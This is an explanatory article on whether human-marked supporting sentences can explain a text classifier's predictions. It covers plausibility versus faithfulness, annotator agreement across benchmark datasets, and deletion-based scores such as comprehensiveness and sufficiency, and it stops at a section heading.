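# Sentence-level rationales as explanations for text classifiers: what human-marked supporting sentences can and cannot show about model reasoning

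## What a supporting sentence is asked to explain

A text classifier is a program that assigns a document one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "favourable" or "unfavourable" for a film review. Most classifiers learn from documents that people have labelled. Some of those people also mark the text that led them to the label, which researchers call a rationale. Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, use the word for sentences that directly support a document's category. In other datasets, rationales are phrases or single words.

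Software can also display a sentence beside a classifier's label as support for that label. This sentence is supposed to show how the classifier computed the label, whereas a sentence highlighted by an annotator records why a person chose one. The central question in research on sentence-level rationales is how much annotators' highlights can reveal about the classifier's computation.

### From a document to a probability

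In *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work through an example in which a short film review is represented by six numbers, including its counts of positive words (three) and negative words (two). They multiply each number by a weight, then add the results and a constant. The total, 0.833, is a raw score called the logit. A logit can take any value, and a larger one means more evidence for the label. Another function converts 0.833 into a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive.

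A classifier with several labels computes one logit for each. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all, which gives probabilities that add up to one. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, the largest of six logits, 3.2, becomes a probability of 0.74, and the next largest, 1.2, becomes 0.10. Each probability depends on all the logits, so a sentence can make "negative" more probable just by lowering the logit for "positive".

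Neural classifiers replace hand-made counts with vectors, lists of numbers that the network learns to compute from the text. The network in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) combines the words of each sentence into a sentence vector. It scores each sentence vector against a learned query vector, then applies a softmax to turn the scores into attention weights, one per sentence, that add up to one. It multiplies each sentence vector by its weight, sums the results into a document vector, and computes the logits from that. Training adjusts all the network's parameters to predict the document labels, without any labels showing which sentences should get more weight.

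Zhang and colleagues' model instead learns its sentence weights from annotators' marks. One component estimates the probability that an annotator would mark a sentence as a rationale, and the model scales the sentence's vector by that estimate.

### One highlight, several meanings

Take an invented negative review of a film:

- S1: "The director's last film came out in 1997."
- S2: "The two leads are fun to watch."
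- S3: "The score is lovely."
- S4: "The film ultimately fails."
- S5: "I cannot recommend it."

The annotator labels the review negative and marks only S4.

Suppose an attention-based classifier processes the review, with the invented numbers below. A sentence's "score" is the logit for "negative" minus the logit for "positive" that its vector would give by itself. With two labels, the prediction depends only on the difference between the logits.

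| Sentence | Annotator's mark | Attention weight | Score | Weight × score | Probability of "negative" without the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | no | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| S2 | no | 0.15 | −2 | −0.30 | 0.86 |
| S3 | no | 0.15 | −2 | −0.30 | 0.86 |
| S4 | yes | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| S5 | no | 0.25 | 6 | 1.50 | 0.42 |

The products add up to 1.25, which the softmax turns into a probability of 0.78 for "negative". A screen that highlights the most heavily weighted sentence will show S4, which the annotator also marked. But S4 had little effect on the prediction. Removing S5 lowers the probability to 0.42 and flips the label to "positive". Removing S4 instead raises the probability slightly, from 0.78 to 0.80, because the attention weights must still add up to one and S4's share passes to the other sentences, including S5. Removing the remark about 1997 also raises it to 0.80.

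A yellow bar over S4 could mark the sentence a person gave as the reason for the true label, the sentence a model weighted or selected, or text that changed the model's output. In the example, S4 fits the first two descriptions but not the third. A sentence can have a high weight without having much effect on the label, because the weight only scales a vector, and the effect depends on what the vector contains. Zhang and colleagues move quickly from the second description to the third when they write that the sentences with the highest rationale estimates are, by construction, those their model relied on most. That may often be true in practice, but the construction doesn't guarantee it.

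The arithmetic also assumes that each sentence's vector comes from that sentence alone. In the network of Yang and colleagues, a further layer passes information between sentences before the weighting, so the vector at S4 may contain information from S5. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) make the same point about words in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. They argue that a weight on such a vector reflects an unknown interaction among all the inputs, so a heatmap that assigns that weight to one word is misleading. Researchers have long disputed how far attention weights explain predictions despite this.

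### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, still sorts its measures of explanation under these two headings.

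Researchers often measure plausibility as overlap with human marks, but a sentence can convince readers without being one the annotator marked. A program that displayed S5 ("I cannot recommend it") for the film review would score zero against this annotator, though few readers would object to that sentence as support for a negative label.

As an example of plausibility without faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg point to systems that add a separate text generator to a classifier and train the generator on explanations people wrote. The generator learns to produce what people would say, but nothing in that training ties its output to the classifier's computation. A highlighter trained on annotators' marks is the sentence-level equivalent. It would display S4 for the film review whether the classifier had used S4, S5 or the year 1997.

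The reverse can happen if a classifier has learned an unreliable pattern. Suppose that in the training data, most reviewers who gave the date of a director's previous film disliked the new one, and that the classifier now outputs "negative" because of S1. Displaying S1 would then be a faithful report, but most readers would take it for a malfunction. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) gives a real example in classifiers of arguments, which tend to rely on the vocabulary of particular topics and miss the general structure of argument. A developer looking for such a fault would find the implausible highlight more useful than a plausible one.

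Measurements also show that the method that agrees best with human marks can do worst on a test of which words affect the classifier's output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) compared three ways of scoring the importance of words on *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales: attention weights, gradients (how strongly the output responds to small changes in a word's vector) and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. Attention agreed best with the human marks on five of the seven datasets, but on all seven it scored lowest on comprehensiveness, which is how much the predicted label's probability falls when the top-scoring words are deleted. These results are for words rather than sentences, and deletion is an imperfect test.

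Jacovi and Goldberg warn against confusing plausibility with faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it leads the judge to trust a process they have never seen. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg even object to the word "rationale". The field first used it for people's justifications of their labels. Using it for a model's highlight implies a human kind of intent, though the model may have produced the highlight quite differently.

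*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* rules out using human judgement to test faithfulness, because people who cannot see the model's reasoning process cannot judge whether an explanation matches it. Anyone who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need it. The paper also excludes human-provided gold labels, because an explanation should work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. In the film review, for example, the annotator marked S4, which supports a negative label. If a classifier calls the review positive, it may well have relied on S2 and S3, so a faithful explanation of the error should differ from the annotator's.

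Explanations can help people make better decisions without accurately describing the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model used.

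### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Researchers have tended to test faithfulness by looking for a case in which the explanation does not match the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg think this is unproductive because the search will nearly always succeed. An explanation approximates the computation and so loses information, and by the pigeonhole principle (with more pigeons than holes, two must share) it must differ from the computation on some inputs. For example, a review of five sentences allows only 31 non-empty sets of highlighted sentences, while the weights and scores in the table above could take any number of values, so very different computations must produce the same highlight on S4.

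Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strictly faithful explanation is a "unicorn" and that the field needs a graded measure of whether a method is faithful enough to be useful, which they leave to others to develop. The grade might vary by model and task, so a method could work well for the sentiment of film reviews and badly for question answering. It might also vary across inputs, so a user could trust a method's explanation of one decision even if the method fails elsewhere. The pigeonhole argument is sound, but it gives no estimate of how often or how badly a typical explanation goes wrong, which a user would want to know.

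Jain and colleagues seem to contradict Jacovi and Goldberg, but they disagree mostly over what an explanation has to report. Jain and colleagues split a classifier into one part that extracts a piece of the document and an independent part that predicts the label from that piece alone. They call an explanation faithful if it reflects the information the model used, so they argue that the extracted text is faithful by construction, however complicated the predicting part may be. A predictor that receives only S4, for example, cannot have used S5. Jacovi and Goldberg ask about the reasoning process, which includes what the predictor did with S4. The architecture can guarantee which text was available to the predictor, but it does not show how that text led to the label or why the extracting part chose it.

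### Why whole sentences

*Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) splits documents into sentences as a compromise, because a sentence captures enough meaning to work with while limiting how much information each candidate holds. A person can read a highlighted sentence and see roughly what it is evidence for, which is rarely possible with a highlighted word such as "the". Using sentences also greatly reduces the number of possible highlights. The 27 words of the film review allow more than 134 million non-empty highlights, while its sentences allow 31.

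Marking sentences also takes little additional effort, according to Zhang and colleagues, who describe it as a natural thing to ask of annotators. *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro, 2022) attributes this to annotators already looking for a justification, if only implicitly, when they choose a label.

Marking whole sentences loses detail about the words inside them. A mark on S4 does not show whether "fails", "ultimately" or the combination mattered. Yang and colleagues print a restaurant review in which one sentence opens with "I don't even like scallops" and then calls the restaurant's own scallops amazing. The first half reads like a complaint, but the sentence as a whole is strong praise. Highlighting all of it cannot show which half a classifier used. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge this limit in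 their own model, which predicts from a single selected sentence. They say the selection is faithful at the sentence level but does not indicate whether all the information in that sentence mattered. Sometimes researchers discard the finer detail themselves. Zhang and colleagues used film reviews in which annotators had marked phrases, and widened each mark to the full sentence to suit their model.

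A highlight also doesn't show how sentences combine. "Ultimately" in S4 has force because S2 and S3 have just praised the film, and in the table those two sentences lower the total by 0.60 without appearing in any highlight. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that heatmaps assume different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption they don't endorse. It plainly fails in an example from Glockner and colleagues. The question is what we see when we see lightning, and answering it requires both sentences of the supporting text: "Eventually the electrons are discharged. This is what we see as lightning."

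## How annotators mark supporting sentences and how far they agree

In the invented film review, the annotator marked S4 ("The film ultimately fails") but not S5 ("I cannot recommend it"), which supports the same label at least as well. Real annotators also leave such gaps, often because their instructions allow it. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) worked with 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. They asked annotators to highlight words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film, or not to see it, and to mark enough of them to support the label convincingly. They also told annotators that going back over a paragraph to look for more was probably too much work, and that they could skim plot summaries even if they missed something.

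To measure how long annotation took and how far annotators agreed, Zaidan and colleagues gave four annotators 150 reviews, 50 for each of three tasks. In the first task, the annotators only chose a label. In the second, they were given the label and marked rationales for it. In the third, they chose the label and marked the rationales. Two annotators, AX and AY, co-wrote the paper, and the other two, A1 and A2, were paid students who worked under more controlled conditions.

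Per kilobyte of text, labelling and marking together took A1 1.6 times as long as labelling alone, AX 1.9 times, AY 2.4 times and A2 4.5 times. Zaidan and colleagues describe this as roughly double the time for everyone except A2. All four annotators were faster doing both jobs at once than doing them separately, though AY saved very little. These times are hard to reconcile with the view of Zhang and colleagues that marking takes little additional effort, unless whole sentences are much quicker to mark than phrases.

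The annotators marked between 5 and 11 rationales per review on average. The table gives the percentage of each annotator's rationales that overlapped with someone else's.

| Annotator | Rationales per review | Overlap with A1 | With A2 | With AX | With AY | With anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5.02 | – | 69.6% | 63.0% | 80.1% | 91.4% |
| A2 | 10.14 | 42.3% | – | 50.2% | 67.8% | 80.9% |
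| AX | 6.52 | 49.0% | 68.0% | – | 79.9% | 90.9% |
| AY | 11.36 | 39.7% | 56.2% | 49.3% | – | 75.5% |

A2 marked at least part of 69.6% of A1's rationales, but A1 marked at least part of only 42.3% of A2's, mainly because A2 marked twice as many. The annotators seem to have found the same obvious passages but differed in how many more they marked. So the lack of a mark doesn't show that an annotator judged a sentence irrelevant. If a program reproduced A2's marks perfectly, more than half of them would count as wrong when graded against A1's.

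These figures also overstate agreement, because any shared text counts as an overlap, however short, and each pairwise comparison leaves out the reviews that the two annotators labelled differently.

Two people can agree that a passage matters but disagree about which label it supports. In the third task, AY partly highlighted four of the review passages that AX had marked as support for a positive label, but offered them as support for a negative one. AY's labels were wrong, but the passages are ambiguous. One begins "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". Another calls *Beloved* "an incredibly difficult chamber drama paired with a ghost story", and "difficult" could be a complaint or a compliment.

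### What the instructions ask for

Most of the film-review marks come from a single author, A0, who marked 1,800 reviews already knowing their labels, which came from the film reviewers' own ratings. A0's marks therefore show what A0 found in the text to support each label, not why anyone chose it. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) instead instructs annotators to decide first whether a sentence about a film is positive, negative or neither, then mark the evidence for their own choice. A mark made this way is closer to a reason for a decision, though it may support a mistaken choice, as AY's did.

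Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, had annotators choose the label and the evidence together. Annotators checked 185,445 short factual claims against the introductions of Wikipedia pages and labelled each as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They judged whether the selected sentences alone gave them strong reason to believe the claim true or false. They had to set aside what they knew about the world, so an annotator might be quite sure that a claim was false and still have no sentence to mark. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer was not enough to refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships.

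In other datasets, annotators write the questions as well as mark the evidence. To build MultiRC, Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Beyond the Surface*, asked people to write questions about a paragraph and list the sentences needed to answer each one. They kept questions that needed two to four sentences. They then showed other workers each question with one listed sentence at a time, and dropped the question if a majority thought one of the sentences alone was enough to answer it.

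In MultiRC, annotators mark supporting sentences for each question, and the same marks apply to all of its candidate answers. For example, one question is about who is stalking a woman called Mary. The same sentences are the rationale for labelling "Timothy" true and "Her Boyfriend" false, so the marks alone do not show which label they support.

Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues hired doctors to build the Evidence Inference dataset, described in *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019). One doctor found a snippet reporting a result and wrote a question about it, such as whether a drug significantly reduced some symptom compared with a placebo. A second doctor answered the question from the full article and independently marked a supporting snippet. A third checked both and rejected 7.1% of the rationales. *Evidence Inference 2.0* (2020) used largely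 the same procedure to enlarge the dataset to 12,616 questions about 3,346 articles.

The four datasets differ greatly in how much text annotators had to search and how much of it they marked. The lengths and percentages below are for the versions that DeYoung and colleagues prepared for the ERASER benchmark. Tokens are words and punctuation marks.

| Dataset | Average document | Unit marked | Share of text marked | What the marks should cover |
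|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 774 tokens, 37 sentences | Words and phrases | 9.35% | Enough to convince |
| FEVER | 327 tokens, 12 sentences | Sentences | 20.0% | Enough to settle the claim |
| MultiRC | 303 tokens, 15 sentences | Sentences | 17.4% | Every sentence needed for the answer |
| Evidence Inference | 4,761 tokens, 156 sentences | Free snippets | 1.34% | A snippet supporting the answer |

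### Some of the evidence or all of it

Two marked sentences may each be enough to support a label, or they may be enough only together. Glockner and colleagues give an example from FEVER in which the claim is that Joan Crawford had four marriages. One sentence gives the number, and another recounts three divorces and the death of a fourth husband. Either sentence is enough, whereas a MultiRC rationale should become insufficient if any of its sentences is removed. They also note that film reviews often contain evidence for both labels. Annotators mark only the evidence for the label in question, so praise in a negative review goes unmarked even when it affected the reader's judgement.

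Thorne and colleagues measured how much evidence their annotators missed. For 1% of the claims, expert annotators with no suggested time limit searched all of Wikipedia for every usable sentence. The experts also chose about 95% of the sentences that ordinary annotators had chosen, but the ordinary annotators had found only 72% of the experts' sentences. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", one expert added 34 sentences, most of them about films Kumar had appeared in. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), which describes a competition on the same data, attributes the gaps to a trade-off between speed and coverage. The organisers had people assess the new evidence that competing systems retrieved, and used it to add to the test set.

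DeYoung and colleagues nevertheless class FEVER's marks as more or less complete. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, do not expect them to be. The 72% figure may understate how complete the marks are in the ERASER version, which pairs each claim with one document, because the expert search covered all of Wikipedia. But Carton and colleagues' caution seems right, since annotators were advised to spend no more than two to three minutes on each claim.

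DeYoung and colleagues also paid people to mark some documents exhaustively. The marked share of the text rose from 7.45% to 19.10% in film reviews and from 1.38% to 4.47% in Evidence Inference, although the exhaustive samples were smaller. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) reports a larger difference for film reviews, 7.2% against 31.4% of words. Exhaustive marking is slow, and the medical annotators averaged 31 minutes per article, while Lehman and colleagues' doctors had taken about two and a half minutes per question.

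Some labels rest on the absence of evidence, so annotators have no obvious sentence to mark. In a collection of Wikipedia comments that Carton and colleagues describe, annotators highlighted personal attacks, so a comment labelled "no attack" should have an empty rationale. FEVER records no evidence for claims that lack enough information, and ERASER leaves those claims out. In *NLI4CT* (2023), a dataset about clinical trials, if a statement says that a trial has no placebo arm, annotators give the whole relevant section of the trial report as evidence. This is reasonable, since a reader would have to check the whole section, but it means that the same kind of label has an empty rationale in one dataset and a very long one in another.

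### Agreement beyond chance

Simple percentages exaggerate agreement when people mark little of the text. Two annotators who each highlight a random tenth of the words will agree about 82% of them, mostly because both leave them blank. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the most that could remain:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

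If those two annotators agreed on 91% of the words, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

DeYoung and colleagues report a kappa of 0.854 for FEVER, 0.728 for MultiRC, 0.712 for film reviews and 0.618 for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. They describe all four as substantial agreement or better. However, the FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents, against 99 for MultiRC, 96 for film reviews and 199 for BoolQ. For FEVER and MultiRC, members of the research team marked a sample and compared it with the existing rationales, whereas for film reviews and BoolQ, DeYoung and colleagues compared each hired annotator with the majority vote, which included that annotator's own marks and so raised the score. Because of these differences, the ranking of the datasets shows little about which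 task people find clearest.

DeYoung and colleagues give no kappa for Evidence Inference. They had only one medical professional mark each article exhaustively, and expected people with such expertise to agree. Lehman and colleagues' pilot gives some reason to doubt this. Three doctors answering the same 93 questions reached a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, of just 0.58. It rose to 0.84 after personal feedback on their systematic errors, and was 0.75 on 113 new questions. Those figures measure agreement on labels, and supporting sentences may be harder to mark correctly. When Thorne and colleagues checked 227 FEVER examples themselves, they found only four wrong labels; most of the errors were correct labels with insufficient evidence.

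Some disagreement reflects habits of highlighting more than judgements about the text. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, note that a word may be marked only because the annotator dislikes stopping mid-phrase or prefers one long highlight to several short ones. They collected marks from six more people and fitted a separate statistical model of marking style to A0 and to some of the six. Each annotator's model predicted that person's new marks at least as well as any other annotator's model did, though two annotators' models were interchangeable.

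### Widening phrases to sentences

Zhang and colleagues widened the film-review marks to whole sentences. This made 8.0 of the 32.6 sentences in an average review count as rationales, about a quarter, although the original marks cover less than a tenth of the words. A mark in the ERASER version averages under eight tokens, while Zhang and colleagues' average sentence has 21, so roughly two-thirds of a widened mark is text that the annotator did not mark.

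Widening a marked phrase to the full sentence may add text that supports the opposite label. One of Zaidan and colleagues' examples of a negative rationale begins "the movie is so badly put together". In the instructions of *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, the same sentence opens with "The story is interesting but", which the marked phrase omits. Marking the whole sentence would count that praise as evidence against the film.

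Widening marks to whole sentences also hides differences in their original length. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) contrasts a film review whose marks are very short with another whose marks run over several sentences. After widening, a sentence with one highlighted word looks the same as a sentence highlighted in full. Lehman and colleagues also counted a sentence as evidence if it contained any marked word, and they measured the resulting loss of detail. On a scale where 1 means that every marked word ranks above every unmarked word, a program that selects whole sentences can reach only about 0.92.

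### Keeping the disagreement

When several people mark the same text, researchers usually keep the words that a majority chose. *Disagreeing Rationales* tests alternatives on hate speech, where annotators often disagree. It uses about 20,000 English social media posts, each marked by three annotators, and 7,000 Portuguese comments, each marked by two experts. Krippendorff's alpha for agreement on which words to mark was 0.49 for the English posts and 0.62 for the Portuguese comments.

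The researchers trained classifiers on majority labels and majority marks, then on versions that kept the disagreement. In those versions, each label was a set of shares, such as 0.67 for one class and 0.33 for another, and each word had a graded value instead of a yes or no. They also trained classifiers on the majority label with every word that any annotator had marked, or with randomly sampled words.

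In one of their two training methods, a penalty pushes the classifier's attention weights towards the human marks. With this method, keeping the disagreement hardly changed accuracy on the English posts, which was 0.696 with majority votes and 0.684 or 0.687 with shares, depending on the loss function. A second score, which measures how well the predicted probabilities match the annotators' split over the label, rose from 0.644 to 0.694 or 0.702. But the version with majority labels and randomly sampled words achieved more than half of that gain, reaching 0.676, even though it had no record of how the annotators differed. The researchers also used only one random seed, so some of these differences may be noise.

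*Disagreeing Rationales* concludes that softer representations generally do better. On the Portuguese comments, however, the classifier trained on majority marks matched the human rationales best, with a word-overlap score of 0.745 against 0.655 for the better of the two graded versions. This may be because the experts agreed more and a majority vote discarded less of what they marked.

Two annotators labelled one English post "hate speech" and a third labelled it "offensive". Only the third annotator marked "culture", "refugees" and "idiot", so the majority vote removed these words from the rationale. The classifier trained on votes highlighted the six remaining words and output "hate speech". The classifier trained on shares highlighted all nine words that anyone had marked, but it gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7, even though only one of the three annotators had chosen that label.

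People also disagree when they judge existing highlights. The researchers asked five people to rate a classifier's highlights on 40 posts. In an example chosen to illustrate disagreement, the plausibility ratings ranged from 1 to 4 on a five-point scale.

### A report made without a model

Zaidan and Eisner think it is an advantage that annotators don't need to know anything about a classifier or its features. Other researchers can therefore reuse the marks with quite different software, as many have done with the film reviews. For the same reason, a mark is not evidence of how any particular classifier works. A0 marked those 1,800 reviews years before anyone built the neural classifiers that researchers now compare with the marks. Each mark is a person's partial report of why a label fits a text, shaped by the instructions they received.

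## Testing sentences by deleting them, and how human marks score

Researchers can test whether a classifier used a sentence by deleting it and running the classifier again. Sentences that annotators marked as evidence often score badly on this test. A bad score may mean that the classifier used other text, that the annotator left some of the evidence unmarked, or that the test itself is misleading.

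### Agreement with human marks

Researchers have several ways to score how well a program's highlights match an annotator's. For whole sentences, precision is the share of the displayed sentences that the annotator marked, and recall is the share of the marked sentences that the program displayed. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the film review, the annotator marked only S4 ("The film ultimately fails"). If a program displays S4 and S5 ("I cannot recommend it"), its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67.

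Exact matching is too strict for phrases, because one extra word breaks the match but seldom changes the meaning. In the ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues therefore count a highlight as a match if the words it shares with a marked passage are more than half of all the words the two cover. They also compute precision, recall and F1 word by word.

Some methods score every sentence or word instead of selecting a few. Researchers then use the area under the precision-recall curve. They lower a threshold from the highest score to the lowest, plot precision against recall at each step, and measure the area under the curve. In the earlier table of attention weights, S4, the only human-marked sentence, has the largest weight, so ranking the sentences by weight gives a perfect area of 1. Ranking them by weight × score, which is what each sentence added to the total, describes the classifier's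 arithmetic better, but it puts S5 first and S4 second, so the area falls to 0.5 by the usual stepwise calculation.

The area also depends on how much text the annotators marked. DeYoung and colleagues found that random scores give an area of 0.014 on Evidence Inference and 0.244 on FEVER, so an area of 0.25 would be far above chance on Evidence Inference but about chance on FEVER.

A researcher can compute all these agreement scores from two sets of highlights, without running the classifier. Only comprehensiveness and sufficiency involve running it on altered text.

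### Deleting the rationale, or keeping nothing else

Let m(x) be the probability that a classifier gives its predicted label on the full document x. Let r be the rationale and x \ r the document without it, which researchers call a contrast document. DeYoung and colleagues define the two scores as follows:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

The label stays the same throughout, even if the classifier would choose a different one for the shortened text. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Several papers reverse the sufficiency scale to avoid confusion. Either score can fall below zero. In the earlier example, deleting S4 raised the probability of "negative" from 0.78 to 0.80, so its comprehensiveness was −0.02.

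Suppose a different classifier processes the same review, with these invented probabilities:

| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "negative" | Fall from the full text |
|---|---|---|
| All five sentences | 0.95 | – |
| S4 alone | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Everything except S4 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Everything except S4 and S5 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

S4 alone is enough for a confident prediction, with a nearly perfect sufficiency of 0.01. Its comprehensiveness is only 0.02 because S5 repeats its message. Deleting both sentences gives a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and flips the label, since the remaining text is mostly praise. Low comprehensiveness can therefore mean that a sentence is redundant rather than irrelevant.

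Whether this classifier "used" S4 depends partly on the definition of "used". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that a highlight can mean either that the prediction depends on the text or that the text is enough to support the prediction. They prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. This would happen in the review if the classifier gave a probability of 0.93 for S4 and S5 together. S4 would then be the more sufficient rationale, and the pair would be the more comprehensive one.

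Shanklin and colleagues conclude that neither score is correct in general and that researchers must justify their choice by how people will use the explanation. This seems right, since a developer needs comprehensiveness to find out whether a sentence changed the label and sufficiency to find out whether that sentence could trigger the label by itself.

### How human rationales scored

Carton and colleagues ran these tests on human rationales from six datasets: FEVER, MultiRC, the film reviews, the Wikipedia comments with marked personal attacks, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and E-SNLI. The Stanford treebank contains short snippets from film reviews. In E-SNLI, one short sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Only FEVER and MultiRC have marks on whole sentences. The Stanford annotators did not mark rationales; Carton and colleagues derived them from ratings of each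 phrase's sentiment.

They trained four types of classifier on the full texts: logistic regression, random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees), an LSTM (a neural network that processes words in order) and RoBERTa (a larger neural network that other researchers had already trained on a lot of general text). They then deleted either the rationale or everything else. They reversed the sufficiency scale so that 1 is the best score, subtracting the fall in probability from 1 and counting any rise as no change.

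RoBERTa was the most accurate classifier on all six datasets, but on five of them human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests. Their comprehensiveness, by contrast, was between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa and far lower for the two simpler classifiers. RoBERTa's second-highest comprehensiveness was on the film reviews, which was surprising because the annotators of those reviews had not tried to mark all the evidence.

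Sufficiency scores on FEVER also kept fluctuating as RoBERTa trained, even though its accuracy settled after one pass through the training data. The texts and the marks stayed the same, so sufficiency cannot depend on the marks alone.

A classifier that is never confident will make almost any rationale look sufficient, so the sufficiency result does not necessarily mean that better classifiers rely less on what people consider evidence. If a classifier gives a label a probability of 0.6 on the full text and 0.5 on no text, even an empty rationale has a sufficiency of 0.9 on Carton and colleagues' scale. Their logistic regression behaved much like this on the Stanford snippets, with many probabilities between 0.5 and 0.7.

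### Correcting for the empty input

Carton and colleagues correct for this with what they call the null difference, N, which is the fall in probability from the full text to an empty input (∅):

N = max(0, m(x) − m(∅))

normalised sufficiency = (Suff(r) − Suff(∅)) / (1 − Suff(∅))

normalised comprehensiveness = Comp(r) / N

Here Suff is sufficiency on their reversed scale. Because Suff(∅) equals 1 − N, the normalised sufficiency is 1 − F/N, where F is the fall from keeping only the rationale. They limit both results to between 0 and 1.

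In the review example, if the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.50 on an empty input, N is 0.45, and S4 has a normalised sufficiency of 0.98 and a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.04. If the classifier instead gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 on an empty input, N is 0.05, and the scores are 0.80 and 0.40.

After this correction, the rationales were no longer generally more sufficient for the weaker classifiers, though logistic regression still scored very highly on the Stanford snippets. So the result for five of the six datasets largely reflected how confident the classifiers were, and it is poor evidence that RoBERTa makes little use of the text people mark.

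The correction also explained some odd differences between labels. The nearly empty rationales for Wikipedia comments without a personal attack had seemed highly sufficient because RoBERTa also predicted "no attack" for an empty input. After normalisation, their sufficiency was much lower. On FEVER, deleting the evidence had seemed to affect predictions more for refuted claims than for supported ones, but the gap closed after the correction. In film reviews and MultiRC, rationales for the negative label remained more comprehensive than those for the positive one, so a default preference for one label cannot explain the difference.

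*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that redundancy also limits the scores, so empty inputs explain only part of the difference between classifiers. Edin and colleagues delete features one at a time in order of importance and average the falls in output. In one of their toy models, either of two features alone supplies 0.7 of the output, and either of two others alone supplies the remaining 0.3. In another, both features in each pair must be present. Across every possible order of deletion, the best comprehensiveness was 0.6 for the model with redundant features and 0.925 for the other.

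Even a perfect explanation of the redundant model would therefore score worse than a perfect explanation of the other model. On short reviews from the website Yelp, the highest attainable score averaged about 0.3 for one neural classifier and 0.8 for another. A comprehensiveness of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest possible for that classifier. Rescaling often changed the ranking of classifiers but mostly preserved the ranking of explanation methods within one classifier. Deletion scores are therefore safer for comparing highlights on one classifier than for comparing classifiers.

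### Training on the rationales alone

A fall in probability does not always change the label, so Carton and colleagues also measured accuracy. They trained one version of RoBERTa on full texts and tested it on both full texts and rationales alone. They then trained and tested another version on rationales alone.

On four of the six datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate with only the rationales than with the full texts under at least one of these arrangements, perhaps because the rationales leave out distracting text. Sufficiency predicted these results poorly. MultiRC and the Stanford snippets had nearly the same sufficiency, about 0.85, but when RoBERTa was trained on full texts and then given only the rationales, its accuracy rose on MultiRC and fell on the Stanford snippets.

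Training classifiers on rationales, rather than only testing them on rationales, improved accuracy on four datasets. The improvement was clearest on E-SNLI, but some of it may come from the annotation rules. According to DeYoung and colleagues, annotators had to highlight words in both sentences of a contradictory pair but could highlight only the second sentence of a neutral pair, so a classifier trained on the highlights could learn something about the label from their location. More generally, training a new classifier shows whether the marks contain enough evidence to learn from, but not whether the original classifier used them.

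In a later experiment, removing the human-marked text from the training reports barely changed a classifier's accuracy. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text*, used cancer pathology reports in which specialists had marked the text supporting the site of the original tumour. A classifier trained on full reports was 88.5% accurate, one trained on reports without the marked text was 88.1% accurate, and one trained only on the marked text was 80.1% accurate.

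However, Metzner and colleagues tested all three classifiers on complete reports, so the one trained on the marks had learned from passages averaging about 14 words but was tested on reports averaging about 550. Its low accuracy may be due as much to this difference in length as to missing evidence. The 88.1% is more informative, because it shows that the unmarked text, about 96% of the words, contained almost everything the classifier needed to learn. As with S4 and S5, this doesn't mean the marked passages are irrelevant.

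### Deleting a rationale bit by bit

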